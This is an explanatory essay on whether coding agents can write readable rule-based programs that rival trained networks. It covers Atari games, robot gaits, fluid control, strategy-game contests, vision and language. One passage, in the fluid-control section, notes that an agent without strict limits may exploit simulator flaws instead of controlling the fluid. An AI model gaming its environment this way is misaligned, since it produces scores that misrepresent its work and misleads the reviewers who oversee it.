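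A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* objected that a readable program could be too hard to find directly. Any network built from units like those in the $x^2$ example has an exact equivalent in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a simple formula. That four-unit network becomes: if $x$ is below $\tfrac14$, answer $\tfrac14x$; otherwise, if it is below $\tfrac12$, answer $\tfrac34x-\tfrac18$; and so on. A network with 1,000 such units could need a tree with up to $2^{1000}$ endings. The commenter thought that for many tasks, people searching for such a tree without first training a network would not find it in any practical amount of time. Even if a compact readable equivalent existed, training a network might be the only way to find it.

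Gédéon and Segerie described their reasoning as armchair speculation. They thought the central question was whether plain or modular code could ever beat GPT-2 or AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network.

### A coding agent learns to play Breakout

The first substantial evidence came from a side project that Weng (2026) recounts in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. Weng maintains EnvPool, software that runs the simulated games in which researchers train AI systems. Running a neural network for every check that the games worked took too much computation, so Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the language model GPT-5.4, to write rule-based programs to play them instead.

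A simple request for a program that solves Breakout gave mediocre results. Weng then asked the agent to maintain a whole cycle of work:

1. Try the controls and find out what information the game provides.
2. Write code that locates the important objects.
3. Write rules for choosing moves.
4. Play full games and record the scores.
5. Watch the videos to find out what went wrong.
6. Edit the rules, simplify the code and check that the old abilities still work.

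In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Predicting where the ball will land is simple geometry. If the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle and moves 3 pixels down and 2 pixels right per step, it will land 20 steps later and 40 pixels further right, unless it bounces off a side wall. A version built on this idea scored 387, and the agent improved it in three stages.

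| Score | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| 387 | Move the paddle to where the ball will land |
| 507 | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to one side, so that the ball leaves its repeating path |
| 839 | For a fast ball low on the screen, aim only three steps ahead of it |
| 864 | Late in the game, reduce the sideways aim as the ball approaches, and allow for the paddle's delay |

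The final program reached the maximum score of 864 in each of three games. It read the ball's position from the game's memory. The agent then replaced that part with code that finds the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen, and reached 864 again after seven more games. Weng warns against describing this as learning from the screen alone, because the agent had already worked out the strategy.

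The agent also wrote a program for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The agent chose a rhythmic gait without any hint from Weng, and the program scored about 2,300. The score passed 6,000, a common result for trained networks, after the program began simulating dozens of small variations on its next few movements and choosing the best. The program runs these simulations on its own copy of the simulator, which gives it a nearly exact model of its world.

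### The Atari results and what they leave out

Breakout and Ant might have been lucky choices, so Weng ran the same procedure on Atari-57, a standard set of 57 old video games. The agent worked on each game six times without human help, three times with access to the game's memory and three times with only the screen. It could not train a network or read the games' source code. Researchers usually report results on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester:

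$$\text{human-normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}}$$

The agent's rules played about as well as ordinary trained networks. With the better kind of input for each game, the rules had a median score of 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO, a standard method for training a network by trial and error.

Choosing the better input for each game tends to raise the rules' score, because the higher of two uncertain results is on average higher than either one alone. Taking the best of all six runs raises the median to 1.18 for the same reason. Without this selection, after about ten million steps of play, the rules had medians of 0.81 from the screen and 0.59 from memory, while the networks had about 0.88 and 0.92. Networks can also do much better than they did with PPO. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human testers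 on all 57 games, although it needed vastly more play.

The rules did best early on, with medians of 0.32 and 0.26 after one million steps, well above PPO's. But Weng counts only steps of play, not the computing power used to train GPT-5.4 or to run it while it read logs, watched videos and wrote code. GPT-5.4 also started with a great deal of knowledge about video games from its training, while a new network has to learn from scratch what a ball is.

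The method failed on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps. One run scored 400 points, against about 4,750 for a human tester, by playing a fixed list of 86 moves. The program hardly reacts to what happens in the game, so it would probably fail from a different start. Like Block's conversation machine, it replays an answer that its author found in advance. Weng says it isn't a general solution and thinks such games need programs that can remember, search and recover from mistakes.

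### Controlling fluids

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, applied the method to 13 simulated tasks in which a controller adjusts jets, heaters or moving walls to influence a fluid, for example to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The agents had the same number of simulation steps as the trained networks, and could not change the simulator, look at its hidden variables or, as Weng's Ant program did, copy it to plan ahead.

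The agents' best rules beat the best trained network on 8 tasks, matched it on 2 and did worse on 3. In a simulation of turbulent flow through a channel, the rules reduced drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the network. The coding agent cost about $12 in fees per task.

The programs are short enough to study. In one task, waves travel down a thin film of liquid past a row of five jets. The program summarises the shape of the wave just upstream of each jet as a single number $s$. It waits 11 steps for the wave to arrive and then sets the first jet to roughly

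$$a_t=-0.35\,s_{t-11}+0.03$$

with some smoothing, and slightly less force at each later jet. Nobody had told the agent about the delay. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets, the agent kept this structure and changed a few numbers, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 more episodes the new version had overtaken the best trained network. Engineers would have a much harder time seeing what had changed in a retrained network.

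The program for a cylinder with jets multiplies each sensor reading by its own fitted weight and adds up the products, as a unit in a neural network does. It fits on a page, but the reasons for the individual weights are hard to see. When the agent received measurements from the whole flow, its best program did worse, scoring −0.33 compared with −0.12 using only the original sensors. A trained network scored about 0. Garnier and colleagues suggest that extra measurements may give the agent more rules to search through. This difficulty with a few hundred readings suggests that such rules would also struggle with photographs, which have millions of pixels.

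On the same cylinder, however, the rules stayed stable when the researchers made the simulation five times longer, while the network trained with PPO lost control soon after the point where its training ended.

Garnier and colleagues also warn that an agent without strict limits may exploit flaws in the simulator instead of controlling the fluid. This matters for AI with readable code too, because reviewers would have to notice such exploits in far longer programs.

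### Was upkeep the bottleneck?

Weng argues that older rule-based systems failed because they were too much work for people to maintain. A rule added to fix one case would break another, and eventually nobody dared to delete anything. Coding agents make maintenance much easier, so rules that were once a burden may now be worth keeping.

XCON, DEC's order checker, fits this account well, since engineers had to change about half of its rules every year. The work of maintaining rules also grows faster than their number, because any two rules may interfere with each other. MYCIN's 500 rules form about 125,000 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. A coding agent can rerun all the old tests after each edit and see which ones fail, so it doesn't have to think about every pair.

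Cyc fits less well because its main expense was writing rules, and it never learned to read well enough to write them itself. Weng's experiments don't test long-term upkeep either, because the rules of Breakout never change, so an agent can finish the program and leave it alone. A better test would be to have agents maintain a system like XCON for several years in a business that keeps changing its products.

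A competition between programs comes closer to this test. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, 2026) collected 12 strategy games from an annual contest at Tsinghua University, along with 1,920 programs people had entered. Agents wrote their own players and revised them after watching matches. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, took first place in six games, and no agent did so in the other six. Agents did much better in games with shorter rules, winning five of the six with the shortest rules and one of the six with the longest.

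One agent, GLM-5.3, had the kind of trouble that Weng describes. In a game about mining and recruiting heroes, it rose from 41st place to 2nd by fixing how it assigned miners and then concentrating its upgrades on two heroes. Two other changes dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and it had to restore its best version. In three other games, it stopped improving even though it kept receiving feedback. Quick tests and saved copies protect an agent's progress, but the agent still has to work out what to try next.

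Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, found another reason to doubt that upkeep explains everything. They designed a small programming language for characters in 14 games, with built-in measures of distance and direction. A search program then tried every short program in the language, skipping duplicates such as "if not b, do A, otherwise B" and "if b, do B, otherwise A". The search ran on a single laptop processor with no language model, and was often more efficient than a coding agent working alone. The two worked best together, with the agent writing an outline and the search filling in the gaps. In one game they found that a mouse should press a button repeatedly to fill the map with cheese before eating any.

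At least in small worlds, older symbolic AI also lacked fast computers and well-designed languages to search in, and neither problem has much to do with maintenance. But people still had to design the language, knowing in advance that distances and directions would matter.

Agents also do better when they can read the rules of the world they are acting in. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the newer GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulators for tasks such as StarCraft combat. The model wrote control programs that matched or beat trained networks after much less practice, and for some tasks it needed none. Kitchens and streets don't come with source code, and Lenat's team never finished working out their rules by hand.

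### Pictures, robots and language

Weng could not imagine an agent labelling ImageNet's photographs in pure Python without a neural network. At least one programmer has since had coding agents attempt a version with ten categories instead of a thousand. Random guessing scores 10% on that version and 0.1% on the full one, so even a good result would leave most of the problem unsolved.

Agents can solve some visual puzzles by writing code. One puzzle in *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) is to draw a red ring around the second largest of several circles. The agents wrote programs that measure the circles, and when the researchers tried 15 of these programs on a new picture, 12 drew the ring correctly and 3 crashed. For a puzzle about finding a route, however, the agent's neural network worked out the route from the picture and wrote its nine corners into the program. That code is readable, but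 it contains the answer for only one picture.

Drawing shows a similar divide. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) compared pictures that GPT-6 Astra produced by writing code with pictures from GPT-image-1, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2025. The pictures made with code won 92% of the comparisons for designs and symbols but only 6% for people and other organic subjects. A programmer can specify a logo with a few shapes and colours, but nobody knows a similarly short way to specify a face.

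Weng's own proposal combines the two methods. Small networks would handle perception, rules would handle safety limits and recovery from mistakes, and a language model would revise the rules. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system built along these lines. Readable code keeps a list of the objects, the steps completed and the checks still to do, and calls trained networks for perception and arm movement. One reason for this design is that a robot network can seem to follow instructions without using them. Gao and colleagues trained one network with the instructions hidden, and it still succeeded in 92.3% of trials, compared with 96.2% for a network that received them. It had learned to guess the task from the scene. A program with an explicit list can detect that someone has closed the oven with one of the ingredients still outside, provided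 the perception network's output is correct.

The robot programs also depend on tools that people built. Gao and colleagues cite tests of twelve leading models in which success fell sharply when the researchers removed the ready-made building blocks for seeing and moving.

Language may be the hardest case. It is easy to describe a completely readable program for predicting text, such as a table with a row for each pair of words, listing the words that usually come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table would have 2.5 billion rows. Each row would be clear, but the program would base each prediction on only the previous two words. None of the experiments above involved writing a better text predictor in plain code.

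### Does this rescue the reply that rules need more time?

The new experiments give defenders of rule-based AI some of what earlier defenders lacked. Weng identifies upkeep as a bottleneck and names a source of labour far cheaper than people. By Liu's estimates, Cyc cost about $7 per assertion, so one of Garnier's fluid controllers costs no more than two Cyc assertions. The programs also passed some tests outside the conditions they were developed in. For many of these tasks, the claim that someone could write good rules used to be an argument from possibility, but now people can download the rules and run them.

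But success at Breakout is weak evidence about common sense. Breakout doesn't require any, so we would expect coding agents to write good Breakout programs about equally whether or not plain code could eventually give a machine general common sense. Suppose the chance of Weng's result was 95% if plain code could do this and 90% if it couldn't. Someone who had put the chance that it could at 40% should raise it to about 41%.

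Newell, Simon and Lenat expected people to work out the rules of intelligence and write them down. In Weng's experiments, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text did that work, using its own knowledge of games, gaits and geometry. Gary Marcus nevertheless thinks coding agents vindicate his long-held view that symbols and networks belong together. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that Anthropic's agent Claude Code is better because it uses classical AI techniques alongside a network, rather than because of scaling.

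Marcus is right that combining neural networks with symbolic tools matters, since a language model that couldn't run its programs would never have found out why the ball in Breakout was stuck. But the symbolic tools are much the same for every agent, and the results vary a lot with the network. Garnier and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and the same simulation budget on seven tasks. On a scale where the best trained network scores about 1, the average ranged from 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 for GPT-5.5. Computers could already run and test rules in 1985, but there was no model like GPT-5.5 to write them.

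People who want readable AI for the sake of safety may not care who writes the code. A finished Breakout program contains no network, so a reviewer can check it without understanding GPT-5.4, which wrote it. This approach already works for control tasks with a clear score and a good simulator, at a known and modest price. It works in part for robots, where the plan is readable but the perception isn't. For a general assistant, the case still rests on possibility in principle, because no method has worked even on a small scale. A readable program that predicted text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, would be a much better sign of progress toward one than programs that won another dozen games.
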